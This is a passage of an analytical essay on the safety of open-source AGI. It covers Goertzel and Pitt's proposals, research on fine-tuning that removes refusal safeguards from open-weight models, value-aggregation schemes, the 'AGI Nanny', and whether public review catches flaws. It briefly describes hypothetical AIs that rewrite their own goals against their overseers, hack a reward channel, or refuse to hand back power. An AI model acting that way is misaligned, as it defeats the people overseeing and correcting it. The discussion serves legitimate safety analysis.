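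Pip's episodic memory records the event, so Pip can compare it with the next pile. Its sensorimotor memory connects Moss's slow movements with the low energy Pip has experienced itself. After several such lessons, Pip forms the declarative belief that a character with plenty should give some to one with none. It builds a procedure for dividing a pile and develops a habit of looking around before it eats. Sharing becomes a subgoal in its intentional memory.

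Whether Pip keeps sharing depends on the top goal that sharing serves. If Pip has the drives of the real test characters, it shares mainly to get company and its teacher's approval, so it may stop when nobody is watching. If one of its top goals is that others should do well, it has a reason to continue.

The teacher would introduce harder cases as Pip developed. At the conventional stage, Pip would learn to give Moss half the berries, because that is what Pip would want. Later it would meet a character that cannot eat berries and needs shade, so Pip would have to reason about a need it has never had. A discussion of justice in general would not be much use before then.

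Suppose Pip can now rewrite its own planning code and discovers that it would gather berries 10 per cent faster if it stopped looking around before eating. Because it is motivated to consult others, it shows the change to its teacher and the other characters, who object. If Pip makes the change anyway, the others can notice that it has begun to hoard. They can examine its goals and refuse to cooperate until it changes back. But if another rewrite made Pip a thousand times better at planning overnight, they would probably find out too late.

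### What a fork could remove

Anyone could copy Pip's published code and try to make a selfish version. Each proposal helps against such a person only if it survives in a fork whose owner wants to remove it.

The six kinds of memory would mostly remain in a fork, because OpenCog uses them for everything it learns and a fork without them would be a poor AGI. But the new owner could make Pip selfish without deleting them, just by removing its initial desire for the teacher's approval. Pip could still tell when Moss was weak and might use that knowledge to rob Moss.

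If the project had published only its code, the new owner would have no teaching to remove, because Pip's lessons are in the trained system. The owner could raise another character from the beginning and reward it for hoarding. If the project had also published the trained system, the owner would start with a character that had already learned to share. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that learned patterns of attention, which fade slowly, might resist unethical replacements. This could delay an owner who wanted to retrain Pip, but a patient one could continue until the retraining worked.

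Stable goals offer little protection against a malicious fork. An explicit list of goals that honest engineers can easily find and check is just as easy for a malicious engineer to edit. The surrounding concepts might preserve some of a deleted goal's influence, but only if the fork's owner kept them.

A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested protecting the AGI's top goal, being friendly, with a public ledger copied across many computers, like Bitcoin's. Nobody could change that goal, and people would have to earn points in the community before they could adjust the goals beneath it. This could protect the original AGI from a corrupt foundation or an error in its memory. It would not constrain a fork, because the fork's owner could delete the instruction to consult the ledger.

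Slow self-improvement may be the proposal most likely to be dropped, because a fork improves faster without it. Even a well-meaning team might remove the requirement to consult people if it feared losing a race. Goertzel and Pitt imagined a similar danger, in which a cautious team competes with a hasty one, each using its own fork of the same code.

The community of AGIs is the only one of the five that could act against a fork, since the original AGIs would still exist. They could not inspect the mind of an AGI that never joined them, but with enough time and computing power they might notice its actions and defend people against it. Goertzel and Pitt compared the community to BitTorrent and Bitcoin, which stay healthy as long as most of the computers in their networks follow the rules. The comparison applies to a bad member inside the network, but neither system prevents someone from running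 different software elsewhere.

So none of the five would stop a capable person who wanted an unfriendly AGI. They could still make the main project less likely to produce one by accident, and most people who use its code might not want to remove them.

### Which proposals need open source

Goertzel and Pitt said that some of their suggestions were generic and others assumed an open project. A closed team could use nearly all five suggestions. It could build the six kinds of memory, follow the stages of teaching, set stable goals and require its AGI to consult people. Many teachers would be useful, but they would need access to the AGI, for example through an online game, and not to its code.

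Of these proposals, the community of AGIs most plausibly needs openness. A company could create a private community, but its AGIs would all serve the same owner and might not object to anything it wanted. AGIs with different owners could check one another more independently, but only if each could find out how the others worked. Publishing the code would help, although each owner would also have to show that its AGI was running that code.

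### How this compares with models in 2025 and 2026

The main language models of 2025 and 2026 get their values in a way that partly resembles the teaching Goertzel and Pitt proposed. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it with examples of good answers and with scores from people or other AI systems. Some developers also write down the values they want their models to have. Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to train its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave.

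The training of current models has little resemblance to an order of moral development. A model learns from moral philosophy and stories about children sharing toys during the same training, and it can discuss justice without ever having had anything to share. Goertzel and Pitt expected such abstract knowledge to be of little use to a beginner, yet it has proved useful for training models. Current models also have no explicit list of top goals. Their values are spread over their parameters, which prevents anyone from finding and deleting a goal like a line of code but also makes the values hard to check.

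Open-weight models allow a more direct test of whether good training lasts once someone else controls the model, and so far it often does not. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports that further training can weaken or remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. It classifies fifteen defences designed to make this harder, evaluates six of them, and finds that these erode as training continues. The developer has to choose a defence before releasing the model, and whoever modifies it can then decide how long to train it.

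The defences may also be weaker than published results suggest. Researchers test them against different attacks and measure success differently, so the results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a common set of tests, notes that defences have held up far less well against attacks by outside researchers than their designers had reported.

These findings count against the hope that a well-taught AGI would resist a malicious owner, but OpenCog's design is different enough that they don't settle the matter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems and finds little research on safety tools made specifically for open-weight models. The paper calls for developers to be open about their research, methods and evaluations as well as their weights. A developer could publish much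 of this information without releasing the model.

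## Proposals for collecting human values and for timing

Goertzel and Pitt did not want a few programmers alone to choose the top goals of an AGI. Two of their nine proposals are about collecting values from humanity at large, by linking AGI to the Global Brain and by helping people who disagree to reach a consensus. Two more are about timing. Goertzel and Pitt wanted the theory of AGI ethics to advance together with the software, and serious work on AGI to start early.

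### Learning from the Global Brain

Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, describes the Global Brain as a self-organising network of people, computers, databases and phones. If doctors in several countries report an unfamiliar illness, and journals, search engines and laboratories spread and test their reports, the network may identify the disease even though no one person knew enough to do so. Heylighen considers this network the important new intelligence on Earth and the engineering of AGI a side issue at best. Goertzel and Pitt disagreed because they expected AGIs to eventually far exceed any system in which people are a significant part. But they suspected that an AGI's early development might go quite differently if it had close contact with the network.

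Some of this contact would be teaching like that planned for OpenCog's game characters, but with many players teaching at once. The AGI might also estimate how well players accept a character, for instance by how often they return to it. The authors acknowledged that this is hard to measure. Popularity is also a poor sign of moral goodness, since a witty bully can have many friends. Open teaching can also go badly. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist abuse.

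The top goals would come from a more deliberate process. People would answer questions about their values and react to real and imaginary cases, and software would look for a consensus. Goertzel and Pitt cited the New Zealand Police as a model of public participation. In 2007 the police invited the public to help write a new policing law on a wiki before a draft went to parliament. Parliament could still reject a bad suggestion, but Goertzel and Pitt did not say who would do this for an AGI.

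Today's language models are much more closely linked to the Global Brain than OpenCog was, because they learn from a large part of the public web. This training teaches them what people value but does not determine which of those values they will act on, so developers still have to adjust them afterwards.

### Scenarios and conceptual blends

Goertzel and Pitt thought the Internet of their day was bad at bringing opponents together. People sought out others who shared their interests, short messages left no room for careful argument, and search engines showed users what they already found comfortable.

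They preferred a method from *Solving Tough Problems*, a 2004 book by the facilitator Adam Kahane. People with opposed views meet and work out several possible futures in detail. They get to know one another, and discussing concrete events distracts them from the abstract principles that usually divide them. Kahane had used the method in South Africa in 1991 and 1992, near the end of apartheid. Participants from across the political divide wrote four stories about the country's next ten years. In one, a new government spent far more than it could afford and the economy crashed. People who disagreed about socialism could still agree that they wanted to avoid this.

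When the method works, the authors wrote, the result is a "conceptual blend" of people's views, a term from the cognitive scientists Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner. A blend combines selected features of two ideas into a new whole with features of its own. A houseboat, for example, has the kitchen and beds of a house and floats like a boat, and its owner can move to another town without packing. Averaging the measurements of houses and boats would not produce a houseboat. For a blend of political views, everyone involved must also agree that it keeps enough of what mattered to them.

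### One disagreement, three methods

Goertzel and Pitt called the result they wanted "coherent blended volition" (CBV). It grew out of two earlier proposals, Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and Goertzel's coherent aggregated volition (CAV).

Suppose an AGI manages the land in a valley of 100 people. Sixty farmers want it to clear the whole forest for crops. The other forty hold the forest sacred and want every tree left standing. The farmers believe the cleared land will feed their grandchildren, but they are wrong about the slopes, where rain would wash the soil away within ten years.

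*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AGI itself work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and were more like the people they wished to be. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. In the valley, the AGI might predict that the farmers would spare the slopes if they knew about the soil. It might also find that some of the forty object mainly out of resentment toward the farmers, which they wish they did not feel. It would then give this part of their objection less weight.

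CEV would weigh how strong and clear people's preferences are, not only how many people hold them. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent, and that stopping something should take less agreement than doing it. So if sixty people wanted a burial ground cleared and forty wanted it kept, the forty could probably protect it more easily than the sixty could get it cleared. He treated such rules as provisional, and within two days of writing them he doubted that they belonged in the AI's starting design.

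CEV can fail if the AGI predicts people wrongly, or if it correctly predicts that they would be unkind. Yudkowsky called it a real possibility that 80 per cent of people would stay selfish even after extrapolation and would vote to take all influence away from the rest. He did not want programmers to rule this out in advance, since they would then be imposing their own values on everybody. His main suggested safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off.

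CAV uses people's present views. In a blog post, Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, describes each person as holding a "gobs", short for "goal and belief set". An optimisation program searches for a new set that scores well on four measures:

- it is logically consistent;
- it is compact, so that a short description can express it;
- it is similar, on average, to the sets people actually hold;
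- there is good evidence for its beliefs.

The third measure depends on how one takes the average, which Goertzel left open. Suppose that in the valley, the distance between two views is the difference in the share of the forest they would clear, and the program minimises the average of that distance raised to some power *p*. If *p* is 1, it clears the whole forest, because that fully satisfies the majority. If *p* is 2, it clears 60 per cent. As *p* grows very large, the share approaches half. These differences come only from the programmers' choice of *p*, since the villagers want the same things in all three cases. The other measures would shift these answers, for instance by counting against the farmers' belief about the slopes, but each also has settings that must be chosen.

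Goertzel called such choices "a feature not a bug", because different groups could use them to produce different human-friendly goal systems. But whoever makes these choices can decide the outcome. Ed Porter, a commenter on *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, wanted the method to pay more attention to how much each goal matters, since people commonly think it fair for something that matters greatly to a minority to outweigh a milder wish of the majority. Without such a weighting, the reverence of the forty counts for no more than a mild preference.

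Under CBV, the villagers work out a plan themselves. Farmers and forest-keepers meet in mixed groups and describe what the valley would be like in thirty years under each side's plan. The farmers talk about a famine they remember, and the forest-keepers about ancestors buried under the oldest trees. Somebody then suggests a plan that neither side had at the start, which is to grow fruit and nuts beneath the canopy and clear only the flat ground away from the graves. The new plan counts as agreement if both sides accept that it keeps enough of what they care about.

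Coherent Blended Volition (CBV) can fail if the best speakers dominate or if one side refuses to take part. The participants could also agree on a mistake. For example, if none of the villagers in a valley know about the soil, they may agree to clear a slope that will be useless in ten years. An AGI using Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) is supposed to notice such a mistake.

Goertzel and Pitt said they changed the name from Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV) to Coherent Blended Volition (CBV) because people took CAV to mean an average of different views, which Goertzel had not intended. The misreading is understandable, since the method scores average similarity. They also made a more important change, which was to have people find the answer in the 2012 version instead of the optimisation program proposed in 2010.

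### Does a person want what the AI says he wants?

Goertzel mainly objected that CEV might override people's choices about their own lives. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, although he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and would be horrified by the decision if he hated less. The AI should therefore not count the murder as part of what Fred wants. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel changed the story so that Fred decides to marry Susie. The AI discovers that she attracts him because she reminds him of his mother, and that a wiser Fred would reject the marriage. By the same reasoning, the AI should not count the marriage either. Goertzel thought Fred should find this out for himself, because outgrowing one's illusions is part of being human.

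The example shows that a method which sounds sensible for murder can be intrusive elsewhere. It is a weaker objection to the use Yudkowsky had in mind, because he suggested that humanity's extrapolated wishes should choose a small set of background rules and leave the details of individual lives alone. The AI would then probably have no reason to interfere with the wedding. He also thought that a person helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily accept after hearing the reasons, but he held that a powerful AI needed different precautions. He saw little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him an AI that would grant even a wish dangerous to Fred himself once he had dismissed its warnings.

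Goertzel also had some experimental evidence from his reasoning software. When the software repaired an inconsistent set of beliefs one at a time, it sometimes ended up with a set very far from the original, even though a consistent set existed close by. He acknowledged that this was not quite the same as CEV. The finding is a reason to worry that a long series of sensible corrections could produce a strange result, but it is weak evidence about how people mature because it comes from a program's beliefs.

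### What if people's wishes do not converge?

Goertzel and Pitt saw no strong reason to believe that humanity's wishes would converge under extrapolation. Even equally intelligent people can differ greatly in their ethics because they have had different experiences, in different orders. Even if the wishes did converge, the result might not reflect human needs in any way that people could understand.

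Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this. He hoped that better knowledge would remove disagreements about facts. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out because each group hates a different enemy, while goodwill towards everyone adds up. But he accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent. In that case the AI must not force an answer, and the attempt should "fail visibly and safely".

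The objection also applies to CBV, in some ways more strongly. Its participants have only their present knowledge and patience, so they are likely to agree less often than the idealised people of CEV. But CBV needs less convergence than CEV because its participants don't have to want the same thing. The villagers can accept the orchard while still disagreeing about whether trees are sacred, much as South Africans accepted a constitution without agreeing about socialism.

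Some disputes can't be resolved by blending the two sides' views. If the forty believe that cutting down even one healthy tree is sacrilege, no plan that clears any ground will preserve what matters most to them. Goertzel and Pitt accepted that people sometimes have to agree to disagree, but did not say what the AGI should then do. Doing nothing would favor the forty, because leaving the forest standing gives them everything they asked for.

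CBV is also hard to apply to billions of people. South Africa's leaders had an urgent reason to settle, and a few dozen of them could meet in one room. Goertzel and Pitt suggested that an AGI could moderate discussions and summarise expert opinion over several rounds. It might also make minor decisions from profiles of people's beliefs, while people remained free to take part directly in contentious ones. These ideas bring back the problem Goertzel and Pitt hoped to avoid, because an AGI that chose the participants and wrote the summaries would have a large influence on the result before anyone had settled its goals. Predicting a person's vote from a profile is also a form of extrapolation.

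### Ethics as negotiation

John Gray Cox's 2015 paper, which criticised teaching ethics through fixed dilemmas, describes more fully how people might reach a blend. Cox argued that most ethical theories are "monological", meaning that one person who has the right principle and the facts can work out the answer alone, as a judge does. He wanted AGIs to learn a "dialogical" ethics, in which the people affected talk until they reach an outcome none of them could have specified beforehand.

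The techniques come from the study of negotiation. One is to look for the interests behind people's stated positions. The farmers' position is that the forest should be cleared, but their interest is in having enough food, which an orchard can also provide. Another is to come up with options that would benefit both sides before choosing among them. Cox thought an AGI could learn such skills, though no fixed algorithm could replace the conversation.

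Cox called his principle of treating others as they wish to be treated the "Rainbow Rule", in contrast to the Golden Rule. The Golden Rule works well among people who want similar things, but someone who follows it among strangers may impose his own tastes on them. Cox also redefined objectivity, arguing that an ethical judgement becomes more objective as it takes in more of the affected points of view and need not follow from a universal law.

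He recognised that everyone in a negotiation may agree to something that harms people who are not there. The villagers' plan, for example, might flood a town downstream. He therefore wanted negotiators to consider absent people and other creatures. But somebody has to decide who counts as affected, and those present cannot settle that fairly by talking among themselves. Yudkowsky's proposal has the same difficulty, since its programmers must decide whose wishes the AI extrapolates first.

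Cox saw a further problem that better negotiation would not solve. An unethical AGI might harm people, but an ethical one might also act against human interests, because people treat one another and the natural world so badly. He proposed that people try to become more ethical while they build ethical AGIs. This is good advice, but people are unlikely to change enough before AGI is built.

### Asking the public about the values of language models

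Companies have since tried small versions of these ideas. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans which rules an AI should follow. Participants voted on one another's suggestions through Polis, a website that groups voters by their pattern of answers and finds statements supported across the groups. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it.

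In August 2025 OpenAI published a larger comparison of public opinion with company policy. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked different answers to the same requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, found that the two mostly agreed, and changed some passages where they differed. It declined or postponed other changes.

Both exercises are closer to CAV than to CBV, because participants gave their opinions separately and software or staff combined the results. No participant had to work with an opponent on a plan that both could accept. Selecting statements with support in every group also tends to leave out the hardest questions, because those divide the groups.

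An experiment by Google DeepMind, published in *Science* in 2024, was closer to a blend. Small groups in Britain gave their opinions on political questions, a language model drafted a joint statement, and the model revised it after the participants criticised it. The participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators more often than not, and their views moved somewhat closer together. This supports Goertzel and Pitt's guess that an AI could moderate a disagreement, though the participants were discussing public policy and did not have to live with the result.

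In each of these exercises, the companies chose the questions and kept the final decision. Anthropic's staff wrote most of the new constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, with comments from outside experts. So far the public has only been consulted, which falls short of the process Goertzel and Pitt imagined for setting an AGI's highest goals.

### The AGI Nanny

Collecting values and learning how to build them into a machine would both take time. Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGI to advance slowly enough for researchers to revise their ideas about ethics at each stage, which they called "measured co-advancement". They thought a world government could enforce this pace, but none existed and, judging from history, one would probably have its own dangers.

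They therefore discussed an "AGI Nanny", a machine at least as intelligent as a human, with the power to watch and police the world. It would let most science continue but would forcibly prevent anyone from building a highly advanced AGI, or certain other dangerous technologies, too early. Once people understood AGI and its ethics well enough, it would give up control.

Goertzel (2011) had described the machine in more detail in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, which he considered a modest gap. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and a huge number of robots, and it would help end disease and scarcity. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, from rapidly becoming more intelligent, and from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It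 would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he admitted was arbitrary.

Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that it allows ever smaller groups to do ever more damage, and that people are becoming less able to monitor it. He also thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that stayed Friendly while it improved itself without limit. He added that permanently restricting new technology would be undesirable. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), an academic paper on the same idea, also considers a Nanny that would prevent superhuman AI forever.

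The claim that a Nanny would be easier to build is the most doubtful. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute suggested that building a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel is probably right that goals are easier to preserve in a machine that does not redesign itself. But its makers would still have to specify those goals correctly before giving it control of the world, and Goertzel called this a tough problem without a perfect solution. He wanted the Nanny to stay open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood its goals, but conceded that it might misunderstand that instruction too. The Nanny would also be inhibited from taking unpopular actions, so it would have to predict what people would think if they knew more, the part of CEV that Goertzel distrusted.

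The proposal also fits badly with Goertzel and Pitt's distrust of self-appointed elites. Goertzel wrote that a Nanny would need either unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party that installed it "without asking everybody else's permission". That party would be an extreme example of a self-appointed elite. Goertzel, who described himself as a rebel who hated bosses, compared the Nanny to government, which he considered unpleasant but necessary. But citizens can replace many governments, whereas a machine that controls the police, the robots and the surveillance would be almost impossible to remove if it refused to give up power.

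Open code makes the Nanny's job harder, because if anyone can download most of an AGI, the Nanny has to watch every computer powerful enough to run it. Goertzel and Pitt imagined a race between two forks of the same code. In that race, the careful team would be building a Nanny and the hurried team a rapidly self-improving AGI. The hurried team has less to build, since it can skip the surveillance and restraints, and it can use every improvement the careful team publishes. The careful team would therefore have a strong reason to stop publishing. Goertzel and Pitt treated the race as one of the Nanny's practical difficulties, but it is also a good argument for closed development by anyone who intends to build a Nanny.

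Cox proposed a much milder way to keep ethics and engineering together. He drafted an American law that would require applicants for federal AI research money to say how their work might affect the chance of friendly and wise AI, and to report afterwards whether they had been right. Agencies would also have to spend at least 1 per cent of their AI research funds on ethical and social questions. He modelled the law partly on environmental impact statements, which require builders to consider a question in public but don't prescribe the answer. The law would not have slowed a determined project or covered companies that paid for their own research.

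### Why starting sooner might be slower

Goertzel and Pitt ended by arguing that people should start serious work on AGI sooner to keep its development slow, because the same ideas take longer to develop with worse hardware and programming tools. An early start would give researchers more time to study half-finished AGIs and put careful people ahead of "parties relatively unconcerned with ethics", who could later use brute computing power to rush forward.

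Starting early has a benefit and a drawback, which can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose an AGI requires 100 experiments, one after another, and each takes a month on a 2012 computer. If computers double in speed every two years, they are 32 times faster by 2022, and each experiment takes about a day. A team that starts in 2022 finishes in little more than three months. A team that starts in 2012 and keeps buying new machines needs about four years. It has far longer to notice problems, but its AGI arrives in 2016 instead of 2022, so everyone else has six fewer years to work out how to make one safe.

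This is a good exchange if people learn about safety mainly by studying partly built AGIs, because four years with such machines are then worth more than ten years without them. If safety is mainly a matter of mathematics and philosophy, the later start is better. Yudkowsky agreed that faster computers would make it easier for careless people to build a dangerous AI, but wrote that more computing power "helps not at all" with a Friendly one. He would therefore conclude that safety work should start early, and would have no reason to hurry the AGI.

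Events since 2012 have exposed a weakness in the argument. Goertzel and Pitt assumed that hardware would improve at the same pace whatever AGI researchers did. In the year they published, a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Companies responded by spending heavily on chips and researchers, which shortened the slow period that an early start was supposed to provide. The computing power used to train the largest models has since grown roughly fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade, whereas doubling every two years would give a 32-fold increase.

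The prediction that working systems would teach people about safety was correct. The standard method of training language models on human ratings came from experiments with programs that could already learn, and researchers need a trained neural network to study what happens inside one. The prediction that impressive results would bring more money for work on AGI ethics was also correct, though developers have spent far more on making models capable.

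Researchers learned much less from the weak systems of earlier decades. They had worked on neural networks since the 1950s, but they could not tell from a network that could barely read handwritten numbers whether a more capable one would deceive its testers. Starting early on slow machines helps with safety only if those machines are capable enough to show the faults that matter. By the time neural networks were that capable, companies were competing to build larger ones.

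## Does public review find the errors that matter?

Hibbard wanted an AGI's design to be public partly so that as many people as possible could search it for mistakes. A simple model shows why more reviewers should help. If each of *n* reviewers independently finds a flaw with probability *q*, they all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If each has a 5 per cent chance of finding it, twenty reviewers will all miss it about 36 per cent of the time, and a hundred about 0.6 per cent of the time.

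Reviewers miss many more flaws if they share a blind spot. Suppose flaws come in two equally common kinds. Each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of spotting an ordinary flaw and no chance of spotting a subtle one, because nobody in the field has thought of it yet. The average chance is still 5 per cent, but twenty reviewers together miss 56 per cent of flaws, and a hundred still miss 50 per cent.

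Only people who read the faulty part should be included in *n*. Suppose a thousand people download a program but only ten open the relevant file, perhaps because the others assume that somebody else is checking. If each reader has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a flaw in that file, all ten will miss it about 60 per cent of the time.

### Linus's law in ordinary software

Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Linus's law on the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They used the change log to work out who had worked on each file and with whom, and compared this with the kernel's known security flaws. Files that otherwise separate groups had worked on were more likely to contain a flaw. Meneely and Williams counted this in favour of the law, which depends on developers pooling what they know. But files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a flaw as files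 changed by fewer.

Meneely and Williams (2010) repeated the analysis on the programming language PHP and on Wireshark, a program for examining network traffic, and added 18 months of newly discovered flaws in Linux. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to contain a flaw as files changed by fewer developers.

These are correlations, and the files changed by the most people are often the largest and most complicated. The studies also count people who changed the code, and so could add mistakes, whereas Hibbard hoped for readers, who could not. The figures are therefore a reason for caution about accepting work from a crowd, but they provide little evidence about letting a crowd check it.

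Comparisons of open and closed programs have not shown either kind to be clearly more secure. In *Is open source security a myth*, Guido Schryen compared published flaws in 17 widely used packages of both kinds. He found no significant difference in severity, and the speed of fixes depended more on the supplier's policy than on whether the code was public. He also cited a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing its code. Half of the security flaws present at the start of the study period survived for at least 2.6 years, which Schryen thought seemed to refute Linus's law. Flaws in closed code can last even longer. In 2014 IBM researchers reported one that had been in Windows for 19 years.

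Heartbleed, the most famous failure of public review, came to light the same year. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. One computer could send another a short message, overstate its length, and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the length, so it returned the message along with whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. A volunteer made the mistake at the end of 2011, the developer who reviewed his work missed it, and it remained in the public code until April 2014. The LessWrong post *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012) had already cited OpenSSL as security software with a history of holes.

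OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Internet News' *Linus’ Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) quotes Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, on why such flaws had lasted: "the eyeballs weren’t really looking". When skilled people did look, a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found Heartbleed independently within weeks of each other. So reviewers could spot this flaw, but too few people had read the code.

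Someone using the name Jia Tan deliberately planted the xz backdoor of 2024. They had made useful contributions to xz, a small compression program, for more than two years before its overworked maintainer shared control of the project. The hidden code would have let an attacker run commands on many Linux servers. Most of it was in files disguised as test data, and a piece needed to activate it was in the packaged release but not in the public repository that a reviewer would normally read. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor that March after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. By then it had reached some trial versions of Linux but few working servers.

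Openness gave Jia Tan a way into the project, and it let Freund trace the delay to its cause without asking anyone's permission. But Freund started looking because a running program behaved oddly, and no one reading the code had raised an alarm. An open AGI project would be a much more attractive target than xz.

AI systems have recently made it easier to search code for flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine over a network. This helps the many-eyes argument, because a model can read files that people find tedious, and anyone can use one to search public code. Attackers can do the same, though. Running one model a thousand times also doesn't replace a thousand independent reviewers, since every copy has the same weaknesses. And someone still has to check the reports. The maintainers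 of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI.

### How a Friendliness error differs from a bug

Anyone who finds a flaw like Heartbleed can demonstrate that the program does something nobody wanted. An error in an AGI's values may be much harder to demonstrate. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, a message to the SL4 list, wanted an AI to have an "invariant", a property that it provably keeps however often it rewrites itself. He divided the work into four problems:

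1. Find a class of invariants for which such proofs are possible.
2. Build a self-improving AI that proves it follows the chosen invariant.
3. Find a dependable way to turn a human intention into an invariant.
4. Intend something good.

Errors in the second problem are the most like ordinary bugs, because a reader can compare the program with the invariant. For the third problem, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that provably maximises its "reward channel". The programmer imagines the channel as a big green button that people press when they are pleased. The AI redefines it as a counter inside itself and increases the count. The proof is correct, but the programmer has "proved something unhelpful". Outside readers might catch this by asking what else could satisfy the definition, but not by comparing the code with the specification.

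Outsiders could be especially useful for the fourth problem. A team whose members have similar lives may not notice that the goal it chooses neglects other people, and those people are likely to object. But the team can dismiss their objection as a difference of opinion, and no test will show who is right.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that expert checking would be enough. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces part of his 2012 critique. He imagined that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument from the institute for its AGI's Friendliness, and he still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent. In the simple model, even if a fatal flaw were certain to exist, all 100 would miss it that often only if each had no more than about a one-in-a-thousand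 chance of finding it.

Karnofsky seems to have expected all 100 checkers to miss the same errors. The programmers might state their values correctly without foreseeing that those values would be catastrophic. The AGI might also misunderstand the world in a way that caused no trouble until it had greatly changed its surroundings. He thought complex plans usually fail without feedback, and the institute would have no experiment to learn from. One reply was that Friendliness is hard, but that not trying would almost certainly produce an unfriendly AI. This is a reason to work on Friendliness, but it does not make the checkers more reliable.

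### Legg and Yudkowsky on proof

In September 2006, Shane Legg, who was finishing a doctorate on machine intelligence and later co-founded DeepMind, argued with Yudkowsky about what can be proved about an AI. Legg published two blog posts six days apart, *Friendly AI is bunk* and *Unprovability of friendly AI*. In Hibbard's account, Legg offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to prove only that the AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed, not what it would achieve.

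Legg (2006) proved a related result in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which studies programs that learn to predict sequences of data. He measured the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be roughly that complex itself. But it follows from Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness that nobody can use a fixed, consistent set of axioms to prove that a particular object is more complex than a certain limit. Powerful predictors exist beyond that limit, but nobody can prove from those axioms that a particular predictor is that powerful, because the proof would also show that its complexity exceeds the limit.

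This limits proofs of ability but does not rule out proofs of safety. For example, a machine that does nothing is easy to prove harmless. The blogger Artir, in *on the possible futility of friendly ai research*, reports that Legg's separate proof sketch about Friendly AI turned out not to be solid. A commenter on the post suggested assuming that an AGI is powerful and trying to prove from there that it is safe.

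Hibbard, who took Legg's side, argued that an AI's intentions exist in physical hardware, so nobody can prove that it will keep them without proving that it can control part of the physical world. Yudkowsky had anticipated some of this in a 2004 conversation that another SL4 member quoted on the list. He said mathematical proof could cover only the parts of reality that an AI controls almost exactly, such as its own transistors. Engineers could make the remaining risk of failure very small by using redundant parts, and the proof would include that risk, as the calculations for any reliable machine do.

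Hibbard's objection is therefore too strong when applied to faulty transistors, because engineers can measure their errors. It applies better to human interference, since the proof no longer describes the machine if someone breaks in and rewires it. Yudkowsky also conceded in the same conversation that the hard part was finding an invariant people would recognise as Friendly. For example, an AI told to produce smiling humans might do so pleasantly while it was weak, then fill the universe with tiny smiley faces once it was powerful.

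Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims to prove that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and tractably. He relies partly on Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. But an AGI's builders need a proof about only one program, and they can design that program to be easy to check. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matched its specification, though no one has done anything comparable for a program with general intelligence.

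Even a valid proof would leave outsiders much to check. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems, programs that run across several computers, whose makers had used machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most came from wrong assumptions about the unproven software around them. This supports Hibbard's view that many people should check whether a program meets the conditions of its proof. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong post, argues that any working AGI would have to differ greatly from the idealised mathematics of its designers' proofs, so those proofs would rest on many such assumptions.

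### Finding the flaw in time

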